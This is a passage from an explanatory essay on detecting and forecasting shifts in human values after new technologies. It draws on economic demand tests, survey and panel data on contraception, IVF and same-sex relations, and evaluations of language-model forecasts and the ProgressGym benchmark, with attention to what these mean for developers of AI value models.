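A full test also looks for longer loops, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the data contain no contradictions of any length, a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat implies that one stable, well-behaved utility function could have produced every choice. Chalfant and Alston found no contradictions in American data from 1947 to 1983. They found two in 72 quarters of Australian data, but both were between baskets that cost almost exactly the same, and small corrections to the recorded consumption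 of mutton removed them.

So there was no need to assume a change in taste. This doesn't show that taste stayed the same, because the test often misses real changes. Suppose the family in the table had 20% more to spend in year 2 and bought 6 kilos of beef and 12 of chicken for $96. Its taste would have swung towards chicken just as far. But this basket would have cost $84 in year 1, when the family had only $80, so its choice of beef that year no longer shows which of the two baskets it preferred. Rising incomes hide changes in taste in this way. In the American data, people could have afforded the later basket in the earlier year in only 73 of the 666 pairs of years.

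A change in taste can also be hard to detect when prices barely move. Alston and Chalfant, in *Consumer Demand Analysis According to GARP*, adapt an example in which a consumer spends 10% of her budget on one good in the first period and 90% in the second, while prices change by only 1%. The test detects this enormous change in taste, but would have missed it if she had bought 1% more of that good in the second period. In simulations of a taste change as large as some economists had reported for meat in the United States, the test detected the change only 25% to 50% of the time.

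Adding assumptions makes the test more sensitive but brings back the original problem. Alston and Chalfant describe a study by Yong Sakong and Dermot Hayes, who ruled out preferences under which people buy less of some meat as their spending rises. With that restriction, the American data no longer fitted stable tastes, and the implied changes were about as large as those an earlier study had found with different data and a different method. This is the best evidence for a real change. But when Alston and Chalfant applied the approach to Australia, assuming that purchases of each meat rise in proportion to spending, they found a cumulative shift *towards* beef and away from chicken. They put little weight on that result because the assumption isn't very plausible. The American shift may well have been real, but it probably couldn't be established from prices and quantities alone.

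Someone determined to find changing tastes has an even easier time than someone determined to find stable ones. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, write a person's utility as

$$u_t(q) = v(q) + \alpha_t\, q_1$$

where $v$ never changes, $q_1$ is the quantity of tobacco, and $\alpha_t$ is the person's taste for tobacco at time $t$. They prove that if the quantity of tobacco is different in every period, some sequence of $\alpha_t$ will explain *any* finite record of prices and purchases. They therefore look for the smallest changes in $\alpha_t$ that would do the job. In British data from 1980 onwards, tastes moved further away from tobacco among more educated people.

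Even a fall in $\alpha_t$ needn't be a change in values, because it would also happen if people had merely learned that smoking causes cancer. It is also hard to tell how much of the fall in smoking is due to price. Rees-Jones and Rozema show in *Price Isn't Everything* that media coverage, anti-smoking budgets and restrictions on where people can smoke tend to increase when American states raise cigarette taxes. Researchers can easily mistake their effects for an effect of price.

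A compromise is to allow tastes to change only once. Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, add a fixed term to utility from some unknown date onwards and search for a date that makes all the choices consistent. Many datasets will fail this test, so passing it is informative. But they apply it to online searches, and if a disease outbreak led people to search for symptoms, their method would count this as a change in utility even though people cared about their health as much as before.

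Value models have an advantage here because both options in a pairwise comparison are always available, so rising incomes can't hide a reversal. If someone picks A over B and later picks B over A, with the same information about both, the two choices already contradict each other. But people often reverse themselves without any change in what they want, so a developer needs many reversals in the same direction before they are strong evidence of a change in values.

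### Different people, different questions

All of this assumes that the same people are answering the same question with the same care. For example, this assumption was one of the first things to check when Americans' reported acceptance of same-sex relations fell in 2024.

Suppose 80% of older labellers choose the private option over the convenient one, and 30% of younger labellers do. If 30% of the labellers are older, the private option gets 45% of the choices. Then the developer switches to a different labelling company, and 70% of the new labellers are older. The private option now gets 65%, though no one has changed their mind. Similarly, Chalfant and Alston point out that changes in a country's population or income distribution can shift average demand for meat even if each individual's demand is constant.

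The developer can detect this change in the mix of labellers by comparing answers within each age group. The shares within each group will be the same as before, and weighting the new answers to match the old mix will return the total to 45%. This only works for characteristics that somebody recorded. Asking the original labellers again is better, though some will have left, and those who stay may be unusual.

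Sometimes the mix of people in the population really does change. If younger people gradually replace older ones, average preferences will change even though no individual's do. A developer who wants to predict the population's choices should then update the model, but one who wants to serve a particular 60-year-old shouldn't.

A changed method is harder to notice, because it can affect everyone at once. People tend to give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer than to a web form. Labellers follow written guidelines, so a new instruction to mark down long answers will change their choices immediately. The remedy is to run both methods at the same time for a while and assign people to them at random. Suppose people chose the private option 62% of the time on the old form and choose it 50% of the time on the new one. If people still using the old form this month choose it 60% of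 the time, then about 10 of the 12 points come from the change of form. Without this overlap, a change of method and a change of values on the same date are very hard to separate afterwards.

Careless answers leave a more distinctive pattern. If 40% of labellers start choosing at random between two options, an option that used to get 80% of choices will get 68%, and one that used to get 95% will get 77%. Every option's share moves towards 50% without crossing it. A developer who sees all the shares move this way at once should suspect boredom before moral change. If a majority reverses, random answering can't explain it.

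Developers can also slip in pairs with an obvious right answer, or show the same pair twice. Even the attentive participants in the kidney study changed some of their answers, so the sign to look for is an increase in inconsistency around the date of the supposed break. These checks can miss a labeller who pastes every question into a chatbot, since the answers may be perfectly consistent and right on all the obvious pairs but reflect the chatbot's preferences instead of the labeller's.

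### Options with no past

A new technology can also make a value model fail by creating options that separate things that used to go together. For most of history, when a person's heart or brain permanently stopped working, the other soon stopped too. Then hospitals began to use mechanical ventilators, which could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working.

Imagine a value model fitted to earlier decisions about whether to continue treatment. It scores each patient as

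$$\text{score} = a \times \text{heartbeat} + b \times \text{brain function}$$

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. In the old data the two features are always equal, so the choices reveal only the sum $a + b$. If the sum is 2, the model could have learned that only the heartbeat matters, that only the brain matters, or that each counts for half. All of these fit the past equally well. For a patient on a ventilator with a heartbeat and no brain function, they give scores of 2, 0 and 1. A million more decisions from before ventilators would not help to choose between them.

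Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, works on this problem under the name concept extrapolation, the skill of safely extending a concept or goal from the narrow situation in which it was defined to a more general one. Humans have some of this skill, and he argues that an aligned AI would need more of it, because training data never cover everything. The model of British bank accounts described earlier failed for a related reason, since its data came from before current accounts paid interest.

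In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors consider patients dead once their brains had permanently stopped working. If most people came to agree, a value model that had learned $a = 2$ and $b = 0$ would start making large errors, and its developer might report a structural break in how people value life. But a model that had learned $a = 0$ and $b = 2$ would have predicted the new choices perfectly. Both models fitted the old data equally well, so whether there seems to have been a break depends on which one training happened to produce.

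A developer can at least check where the errors are. If the model still predicts choices between familiar options and goes wrong only for patients who have a heartbeat but no brain function, bad extrapolation is the more likely explanation. New comparisons can then reveal $a$ and $b$ separately, but they can't show whether either has changed, because nobody measured them separately before and some people may have had no view about such patients until somebody asked.

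## Have values shifted abruptly after new technologies?

The ideal evidence would come from asking the same people the same question every year, starting before a new technology arrived. Nobody did this for the plough, the contraceptive pill or in vitro fertilisation. The surviving evidence is mostly a handful of polls from different years, often with different wording. These polls are still informative. If no individual changes their mind, a population's values can change only as fast as its members are replaced, so a faster change in the polls is evidence that individuals changed their minds.

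### How fast values change when nobody changes their mind

Sociologists call the gradual replacement of older people by younger ones cohort replacement. If adult life lasts about 60 years, then each year roughly one adult in 60 dies and a new adult takes their place. Suppose a share $n$ of the new adults approve of something, and a share $o$ of the adults who die approved of it. The population's approval then changes each year by

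$$\frac{n - o}{60}$$

If 80% of new adults approve and 40% of the people who die did, approval rises by two-thirds of a percentage point a year and takes 15 years to rise by 10 points. Even if every new adult approved and none of the people who died did, it would rise by only 1.7 points a year. When approval rises faster than that, some people must have changed their minds, unless the population has an unusual number of young adults or immigrants.

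Cohort replacement therefore changes values gradually. Even if a technology completely changed what children grow up believing, average beliefs among adults would take decades to reflect the change.

### Contraception and premarital sex

The share of American women who had had premarital sex by age 19 rose from 6% in 1900 to 75% by 2014. *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) attributes the rise to better contraception.

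In their model, a young woman weighs the enjoyment of sex against the risk of a birth outside marriage, which would hurt her prospects of work and marriage and bring shame. Better contraception lowers the risk, so more young women have sex even if they would feel as much shame as before. Parents put effort into instilling shame to protect their daughters, and they make less effort once the risk is lower. Daughters also feel less shame when their friends are having sex. In an extended version, churches and governments put less effort into stigma too, since sex is less likely to leave them with a mother and child to support.

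In the notation of the earlier privacy example, $\pi$ (how likely the bad outcome is) changes first and $d$ (how much people would mind it) changes later. The polls fit this order. In 1968 about 40% of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex, but only 15% of women thought it was not wrong or wrong only sometimes. By 1983 these figures had risen to 73% and 45%.

Attitudes therefore moved by 2 points a year, slightly faster than cohort replacement normally allows. Some older women very likely changed their minds. The baby boom had produced an unusual number of young adults, but probably not enough to explain the speed of the change. Suppose women who came of age after 1968 made up a third of all adult women by 1983, and every older woman kept her 1968 opinion. The older women would contribute 10 points to the share of women with permissive attitudes. Even if every younger woman had a permissive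 attitude, the total would be 43%, just short of the actual 45%.

It is much harder to say whether this was a structural break. A sudden jump in 1970 and a steady climb of 2 points a year would produce the same two figures. The figures also may not be comparable. The General Social Survey, one of the sources for the attitude data, began in 1972, so the 1968 figure must come from another poll, which may have worded the question differently.

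The cause is uncertain too. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues fitted their model to facts about modern America, added the improvement in contraception over the century, and reproduced the rise in premarital sex. This shows that contraception could have caused the change, but it doesn't rule out the growth of women's careers or the decline of churches, which happened over the same period. The consequences of sex outside marriage can also change, and alter behaviour, without any new technology. After 1804, French law stopped the authorities from asking who a child's father was, and at about the same time hospitals had to start accepting abandoned children. In 1816 about 40% of births in Paris were outside marriage, though many of the mothers had come from elsewhere to give birth. This looks like a result of changed circumstances rather than changed values, but no polls measured French attitudes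 at the time.

### In vitro fertilisation

Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, a magazine column, presents in vitro fertilisation (IVF) as a sudden reversal in attitudes. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought making test-tube babies was "against God's will". Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978, and within two weeks Gallup found that 60% of Americans were in favour of IVF.

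The two polls measured different things, so the difference in their results is not the clear evidence of a break that it would otherwise be. Gallup explained the procedure, said that some people thought it unnatural and others liked that it let infertile couples have children, and asked which view was closer to the respondent's own. A person could easily think that IVF was against God's will and still pick the second view, or could have objected in 1969 to something vaguer and more alarming than what Gallup described.

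Harris also ran a poll in August 1978, on the same weekend as Gallup, but interviewed only women. The appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a report for the American government, contains both sets of results. In the Harris poll, 52% approved of the procedure, compared with 61% of the women in Gallup's poll. But 85% of the women in the Harris poll thought it should be available to married couples who couldn't otherwise have children, and 63% wanted to prohibit it until further tests had shown its effect on birth defects. Support among American women that weekend therefore ranged from a minority to a large majority, depending on how the question was worded. Opinion may have reversed between 1969 and 1978, but these polls aren't enough to establish that.

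The Center for Genetics and Society, which is wary of human genetic engineering, objects that the story of a turnaround in opinion rewrites history, because people first reacted to the birth with fascination and approval. That is right about 1978, but it doesn't settle what people thought beforehand. If opinion did change that summer, a change in beliefs is a likelier explanation than a change in values. Kiefer recalls in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* that doctors had debated whether IVF could produce a normal child, and Louise Brown was evidence that it could.

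Australia has much better data. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports 14 surveys between 1981 and 2001, each of about 1,000 people. They asked whether respondents approved of IVF for married couples who couldn't have children. Approval was 77% in 1981, fell by 8 points the next year, and reached 86% in 2001. The researchers suggest that bad publicity about discarded embryos may have caused the fall. The fall didn't last, so it wasn't a structural break.

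Australian approval of IVF rose by a little under half a percentage point a year over the 20 years. Cohort replacement alone could have produced this rise. In Gallup's American poll, 71% of people under 30 favoured IVF, compared with 47% of people aged 50 and over. Putting those figures into the formula gives a rise of 0.4 points a year, assuming that the age gap was the same in Australia and that people keep their views as they age. A late jump is also possible, because approval averaged 75% in the surveys from 1982 to 1997 and 86% in those from 2000 onwards, and none of the 14 surveys took place between 1997 and 2000.

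Australians changed their minds much faster about who should have access to donor sperm. The share who approved of lesbian women using it rose from 7% in 1993 to 31% in 2000, an increase of more than 3 points a year, or twice what cohort replacement could produce. But donor insemination was an old technique by then, so this fast change in values probably came from changing attitudes to lesbian mothers rather than from a new technology.

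American opinion on discarding IVF embryos seems to have changed little since 1978. That year, 45% of American women in the Harris poll would have let doctors fertilise several eggs and discard all but one, while 40% would not. In 2024, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*, 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable, but the public split 49% to 43% on destroying frozen embryos. The questions differ and the older one was put only to women, so the comparison is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that people got used to the procedure without settling their disagreement about embryos. A value model trained on approval of IVF could easily predict, wrongly, that people had also become more accepting of everything the procedure involves.

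### Do individuals change their minds?

Polls of different people each year can't directly show who changed their mind. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used data from Americans who were each interviewed three times over four years, at some point between 2006 and 2014. They analysed 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour, from abortion and race to church attendance.

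They compared two accounts of how people answer. In one, a person starts from their previous answer and adjusts it, so changes last. In the other, a person has a fixed disposition, and each answer is that disposition plus temporary influences and error. The accounts differ in what best predicts the third answer, $y_3$:

$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \varphi\beta\, y_2 + (1-\varphi)\beta\, y_1$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant and $\beta$ measures how predictable the answers are overall. If dispositions are fixed, the first and second answers are equally predictive and $\varphi$ is 0.5. If people make lasting changes, the second answer is more predictive and $\varphi$ is closer to 1.

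A survey asked 2,259 people in three interviews whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. If all 257 had fixed dispositions, their first answer would be as likely to be the unusual one as their second, so about 129 would repeat their new answer in the third interview. But 147 did, about 18 more than expected, so less than 1% of the sample seem to have changed their minds for good.

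About 40% of the measures showed no sign of lasting change. On most measures, less than 1% of people made a lasting change over two years, and no measure had more than 5%. Where younger and older people differed, the young usually changed more. On some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, signs of lasting change disappeared after age 30.

Gay rights were an exception. All six questions on the subject showed lasting individual change, at a time when leading politicians, including President Obama, were declaring their support for gay marriage. Support for legal marijuana also grew in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey found that this came mainly from younger cohorts replacing older ones. A developer could have kept up with opinion on marijuana by adding young labellers, but on gay marriage the existing labellers' answers were also going out of date.

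The method can't detect a location shift, because if everyone becomes more favourable by the same amount, the constant $\alpha$ goes up but $\varphi$ doesn't change. The same sociologists partly addressed this in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021). They split the data into 536 sets, one for each question in each group of respondents. Fixed dispositions explained 71% of the sets better and lasting change 16%, with the rest unclear. They also tried a very strict model in which dispositions are fixed and the average answer never moves. It fitted 83% of the sets acceptably and 53% well. Large location shifts within four years therefore seem to have been uncommon, though small ones could have gone unnoticed.

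These interviews took place as smartphones were spreading. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and by 2014 most American adults had a smartphone. There appears to have been little lasting change in most of what Americans told interviewers about politics, family and religion. However, the questions weren't designed to measure what smartphones were most likely to affect, such as how much privacy people expect.

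Longer studies find somewhat more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six long-running panels, points to growing evidence that adults' attitudes and values change after major life transitions. Contraception changed whether and when people had children, so it could also have changed adults' values in this way. However, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covers 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and finds that individual change is common but generally small.

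### Values that outlast their conditions

German reunification was a large, abrupt change in how people lived, with a known date, although it had nothing to do with technology. East Germans spent about four decades under communism and then joined a market economy in 1990. Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that East Germans still wanted a larger role for the state than West Germans did. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism the longest, which makes it less likely that the difference predated communism.

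NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* attributes about a third of the difference between East and West Germans' preferences to the East being poorer and standing to gain from redistribution. The rest looks more like a difference in values or beliefs. The paper predicted that the difference would disappear in 20 to 40 years.

That now looks optimistic. The German Socio-Economic Panel, the household survey behind these results, includes questions about whether the state should provide financial security for five groups, such as the sick and the unemployed. In 1997 East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to say yes. By 2002 the gaps had shrunk by about 4 to 6 points, but convergence then slowed. The gap on support for the sick narrowed by only 1.5 points between 2002 and 2017, and at that rate it would last almost another century. The gap on support for the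 unemployed narrowed much faster.

Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, preferences did not converge significantly after 2002. Most of the later narrowing came from younger people replacing older ones. Even this generational change may be slow, since on two of the five questions young adults born after reunification were more in favour of the state if they had a parent from the East. The survey didn't include these questions until seven years after reunification, so it would have missed any rapid change at the start. But people's preferences clearly didn't shift completely to a new level when their conditions changed abruptly.

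The plough is a similar case over a much longer period. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than farming with a hoe, so where farmers adopted ploughs, men tended to work the fields while women worked at home. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) found that descendants of plough-using societies have less equal gender norms today, both in the attitudes they report and in how many women have jobs, hold political office or run businesses.

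Societies that already favoured men may have been more likely to adopt the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues compared places whose soil and climate suited the crops that benefit most from ploughing with places that suited other crops, and got similar results. They also studied children of immigrants to the United States. Although these people grew up in the same country, those with a heritage of plough farming had less equal beliefs about gender.

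This is good evidence that norms can long outlive the technology that produced them. It doesn't show how quickly the norms formed, because all of the attitudes come from modern surveys. It also doesn't fit well with the model of contraception, in which parents stop teaching a norm once it is no longer worthwhile. Perhaps shame about sex was enough of a burden to maintain that people noticed when they could stop. Norms about who works outside the home may burden each family less, or may remain worthwhile because everyone else follows them.

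### Theories that predict a shift

Two well-known theories link values to material conditions, and neither predicts overnight change. The historian Ian Morris argues that the way a society gets its energy determines which values help it succeed. Foragers tend to be egalitarian, farmers accept hierarchy, and people in societies that burn fossil fuels are much less willing to accept political or sexual inequality. In his theory, these changes take centuries or millennia. His theory also can't explain why some farming societies ended up with less equal gender norms than others, which is the subject of the plough research.

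The political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed that people value most what was scarce when they were young. Those who grow up poor or in danger put security first, while those who grow up safe and comfortable care more about freedom and self-expression. He thought people's basic priorities are largely set by adulthood, so a sudden rise in prosperity should change a country's values only as a new generation grows up. Germany after 2002 roughly fits this pattern of a gradual response to an abrupt change.

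Philosophers of technomoral change, such as Tsjalling Swierstra and Ibo van de Poel, look more closely at how particular technologies affect particular norms. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, sort the mechanisms into three domains. Technology can change the moral decisions people face, as contraception did; their relationships, for instance by making someone less dependent on their family; and how they perceive a situation, as when an ultrasound scan lets parents see a fetus. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* adds that technology can change morality through new moral concepts, such as "brain death" in the ventilator case described earlier.

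A developer could use these mechanisms as a checklist of where to look for change after a new technology appears, but not to estimate how likely a change is, how large it would be or how long it would take.

### How often does it happen?

Researchers study the pill and the plough because values seem to have changed after them, so the cases in this literature are a poor guide to how often technology changes values. Suppose 200 technologies spread widely over a century and values shifted abruptly after four of them. A historian who studied only those four would find a shift every time, although the true rate was 2%.

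Hopster, Arora and colleagues observe in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* that scholars have not rigorously investigated technology's role in moral revolutions, though existing research suggests it may be considerable. To estimate how often values shift abruptly after new technologies, researchers would have to list technologies by how widely they spread, choose the survey questions in advance, and then count the breaks. They would also need to do the same for periods without a major new technology, since values sometimes change quickly then too, as Australian attitudes toward lesbian mothers did.

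The data needed to answer this question mostly don't exist. Kovacs and colleagues knew of no other series of surveys that had followed attitudes to a new medical technique as theirs had. The American panels come closest to an unselected sample, because they cover a wide range of questions, including many on which opinion didn't move. But even they leave out some of the largest changes. Kiley and Vaisey note that in 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question, so the panels, which began after that, don't include it.

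## Can the direction of value change be forecast?

If developers could predict how values will change, they could adjust a value model before it went out of date. Even knowing only the direction would help. A developer who knew that people were about to care more about privacy could give it a little more weight in advance and correct the amount later.

### Forecasting the General Social Survey

Opinion polls offer the clearest test of forecasts about value change, because pollsters repeat their questions. The General Social Survey (GSS) has asked Americans many of the same questions since 1972. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) tests how well language models predict later GSS results from earlier ones.

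The longest test covered 16 questions, on subjects such as abortion, marijuana and trust in other people. An OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, started from 2010 and predicted the share of people who would give the more liberal answer in 2024. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points. Repeating the 2010 figures would have given an average error of 9.2 points. Ghenis reports that the model got the direction of change right for 15 of the 16 questions.

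That 94% is less impressive than it sounds, because the liberal share rose on 13 of the questions and a forecaster who always said "more liberal" would have been right 81% of the time. The question-by-question results also show two misses, although 94% implies only one. The model predicted that opposition to the death penalty would fall, but it rose, and that the share of people calling themselves liberal would rise, but it stayed the same. The model also usually predicted too little change. For example, support for legal abortion for any reason rose from 44% to 60%, but the model predicted 46%.

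Ghenis reports in the introduction that the models did 2.2 times better overall than standard statistical methods such as trend lines, but in the results section that they did 1.44 times better than repeating the last value. The 1.44 figure is safer to use because the question-by-question results reproduce it.

The model may also have benefited from hindsight, because its training text ran until September 2021, which covers 11 of the 14 years it was supposed to predict. That text could have included reports of later survey results, or just a lot of writing by people with newer attitudes. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a model to ignore what came later doesn't reliably fix this.

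Some evidence suggests that the model made little use of any hindsight. In 2018, 62% of Americans saw nothing wrong with premarital sex, and 56% thought the country spent too little on racial issues. The model forecast 56% and 37% for 2024. If it had memorised the 2018 results, it could have done better by repeating them. This doesn't rule out contamination on the other questions.

Ghenis also ran a cleaner test with GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey began. Ghenis prompted the model to answer as a social scientist in 2021 and listed the share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations, which had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% range of 66% to 72%, but the survey result was 55%.

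A straight line through the 2010 and 2021 figures would have given 67%, so GPT-4o's forecast was roughly a linear extrapolation. Using the 2021 figure as the forecast would have halved the error. GPT-4o also predicted 73% support for legal marijuana, with a range of 70% to 76%, and the survey found 68.5%. Both survey results fell outside GPT-4o's ranges. When Ghenis asked for forecasts on 17 questions, the ranges that should have contained the result 80% of the time did so only 59% of the time.

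### Was the reversal real?

Ghenis warns that some of the fall may come from a change in survey method. NORC, which runs the GSS, interviewed people mainly face to face until 2018, used a web questionnaire in 2021 because of the pandemic, and has since used a mixture of methods.

But most of the fall came between 2022, when acceptance was still 61%, and 2024, when it was 55%, and those two surveys used the same method. According to NORC's *What's New in 2024*, NORC chose at random in both years whether to offer each person a web questionnaire or an interview first. In NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS*, a preliminary check of 163 questions, this question is also among those whose answers are less likely to depend on how people respond.

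The rise in acceptance of same-sex relations before the fall is less certain. Acceptance rose from 57% to 62% between 2018 and 2021, just as the survey moved to the web. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* compares 143 attitude questions and finds that on 70% of them, interview answers from 2022 and 2024 are closer to the 2016 to 2018 results than web answers are. If people gave more accepting answers on the web, the measured peak was too high and the true reversal was smaller than it looks.

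A change in who answered can't easily explain the fall either. Between 2021 and 2024, acceptance fell by 7 to 10 points in each of four age groups. It also fell among Democrats, Republicans and independents, though by only 2 to 7 points. Younger people were still more accepting than older ones, so cohort replacement should have raised overall acceptance.

Gallup found a similar fall in separate polls. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), the share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then dropped to 64% in 2023. It stayed at 64% for two more years and was 62% in May 2026. Gallup conducts this poll by telephone, as FOX 13 News' *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026) reports, so the GSS's move to the web can't explain the fall in Gallup's results.

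The first drop alone could have been chance. Gallup (2026) puts the question to about 750 people, with a margin of error of 5 points, so the margin for a difference between two polls is about 7 points. The data scientist Allen Downey argued at the time, in *Backlash of Homophobia?* (2023), that the drop didn't reflect a long-term reversal. Four polls in a row between 62% and 64% are much harder to explain by chance. The last dip, from 64% to 62%, may mean little, because in 2026 Gallup also found record-low moral acceptance of several unrelated things, including gambling and medical testing on animals.

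The two surveys differ somewhat on who changed. Gallup found that since 2022 acceptance had dropped by 21 points among Republicans and 8 among independents, with no meaningful change among Democrats, whereas in the GSS Democrats' acceptance fell by 5 points between 2021 and 2024. Gallup links the change to conservative leaders' campaign against diversity programmes. Ghenis also suggests a backlash, in which progress itself provokes organised resistance. That is plausible, but it is of little use for forecasting because it doesn't predict when the backlash will happen.

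Statistical forecasts of implicit bias also failed in the same years. Researchers measure implicit bias by how much longer people take to sort words and pictures when the pairings go against a stereotype. The psychologist Tessa Charlesworth found anti-gay bias falling so steadily that her model predicted it would reach zero between 2025 and 2045. Then *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V. Increase in bias from 2021-2024* analysed 2.5 million new American responses and found that the decline in several kinds of bias had stalled or reversed. On implicit measures, the largest increases, which included bias about sexuality, were 6% to 13%. On explicit measures, which ask people what they think, the largest increases were 10% to 108%. A large percentage increase can be a small change if bias was close to zero beforehand, as explicit racial bias was in 2020.

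Ghenis treats the fall in acceptance of same-sex relations in the GSS as probably short-term noise and argues that the more important question is what people would value if they were no longer poor or badly informed. As evidence, Ghenis notes that 67% of the richest quarter of Americans accepted same-sex relations in 2024, compared with 43% of the poorest quarter. This fits Inglehart's theory that security makes people more tolerant. But, as Ghenis acknowledges, richer people also differ in education and in where they live, so the gap is weak evidence about what would happen if everyone became richer. GPT-4o's longer-term forecasts, of 66% acceptance in 2030 and 80% in 2100, depend on the upward trend resuming.

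### Trends that come from new generations

Some trends are safer to extend than others. In *Sexual morality*, Downey separates differences between people born in different years from changes that affect everyone at once (period effects). Opposition to premarital sex fell from about 47% in 1972 to about 20% in 2024, mostly because each generation objected less than the one before. Period effects never moved it by more than about 8 points. Opposition to same-sex relations fell by almost 50 points in 30 years, and period effects accounted for a substantial part of that drop.

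Change between generations is easier to forecast because most of the people who will cause it are already alive, and researchers can ask them what they think. In 2021, 79% of adults under 30 accepted same-sex relations, compared with 53% of those aged 65 and over. If everyone kept their views, acceptance would rise by about 0.4 points a year, according to the cohort replacement formula used earlier. It had actually risen by 1.8 points a year since 2010. On this rough estimate, only about a quarter of the trend came from predictable generational replacement, and the rest depended on people continuing to change their minds in the same direction.

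A forecaster could therefore have predicted a slow rise with some confidence, but not a fast one. Even the slow rise depends on people keeping their views, and acceptance among adults under 30 fell by 10 points between 2021 and 2024.

### Nine centuries of text

Polls cover less than a century. To study longer trends, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, collected English-language texts, mostly books and legal documents, written between 1221 and 2022. They trained a small and a large version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, on the texts from each of the nine centuries. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of the past.

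The researchers asked a model about 5,000 moral questions and summarised its answers as 19 numbers, such as how much weight it gives to loyalty. They then compared two methods of keeping an AI system up to date. The first, called following, trained the system on the preferences of the current century's stand-in. The second, called extrapolating, projected the preferences of past centuries forward and trained the system on the projection. With each method, they either continued training the same system from century to century or restarted from the original model for each century.

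The first test measured how well the system matched the current century, and the second measured how well it matched the future. Both used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions. A perfect system would score 8 on the first test and 45 on the second. The table shows results for RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model.

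| Method | Current century, RLHF | Current century, DPO | Future, RLHF | Future, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following, continued | 3.6 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Following, fresh start | 4.3 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| First-order extrapolation, continued | 0.6 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| First-order extrapolation, fresh start | 6.2 | 6.8 | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Second-order extrapolation, continued | 2.6 | 6.7 | 18.1 | 30.1 |
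| Second-order extrapolation, fresh start | 6.8 | 6.6 | 29.5 | 29.8 |

With DPO, following gave the best results on both tests, even though the second rewards matching future values. With RLHF, extrapolating from a fresh start worked better than following. In a third test, where the AI system's answers also influenced the human stand-ins, second-order extrapolation with DPO scored 39.0 out of 45, and the best following method scored 38.6. Qiu and colleagues describe these results as exploratory and far from conclusive.

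The collapse in the third row probably happened mostly because the model stopped giving usable answers, not because it predicted values badly. Repeated training can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, and the researchers scored any round with no usable answers as zero. Such rounds may also partly explain the other low RLHF scores. If so, some of the advantage of extrapolation with RLHF may come from fewer failed rounds rather than better predictions.

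The meaning of "first-order" is also unclear. Suppose the stand-in for the 17th century prefers answer B, recorded as −1, and the stand-in for the 18th prefers answer A, recorded as +1. The formula in the main text sets the change between consecutive centuries to zero, so it repeats the last observation and gives +1 for the 19th century. But a theorem in the appendix describes first-order extrapolation as a straight line, which would give +3, a strong preference for A. The appendix also contains the formula, so it doesn't settle which meaning is intended. A footnote equates following with zero-order extrapolation, which suggests that the researchers meant the straight line.

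If the researchers used the formula as printed, first-order extrapolation trains the system on the same preferences as following does. The difference between 4.3 and 6.2 in the table would then be due to chance, and none of the RLHF comparisons would mean much.

A score near 7 out of 8 is also less impressive than it looks. None of the 19 numbers can be negative, so even two lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average cosine similarity of about 0.75, which would score 6 out of 8.

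The main weakness is the stand-ins, which Qiu and colleagues caution seem to have only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. On some basic moral questions, the stand-ins for all nine centuries look much alike. This might mean that basic morality is stable, but it could also be because Llama 3 had learned from a vast amount of modern text before it was trained on any from the 13th century. Another modern language model had also cleaned up the old texts and translated them into modern English.

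Even with better stand-ins, extrapolation can strengthen or weaken a preference between two answers but can't add an answer that nobody has thought of yet. No projection of medieval preferences would have produced the concept of brain death. Qiu and colleagues think new concepts have been a primary force in moral progress, and suggest that AI systems might help by doing moral philosophy instead of fitting trends.

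### Models trained only on old text

One way to remove hindsight is to train a language model from scratch on text written before a certain date. Several such models now exist. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from English text published before 1931. Ranke-4B is a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a third, TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and learned mainly from books in Harvard's library.

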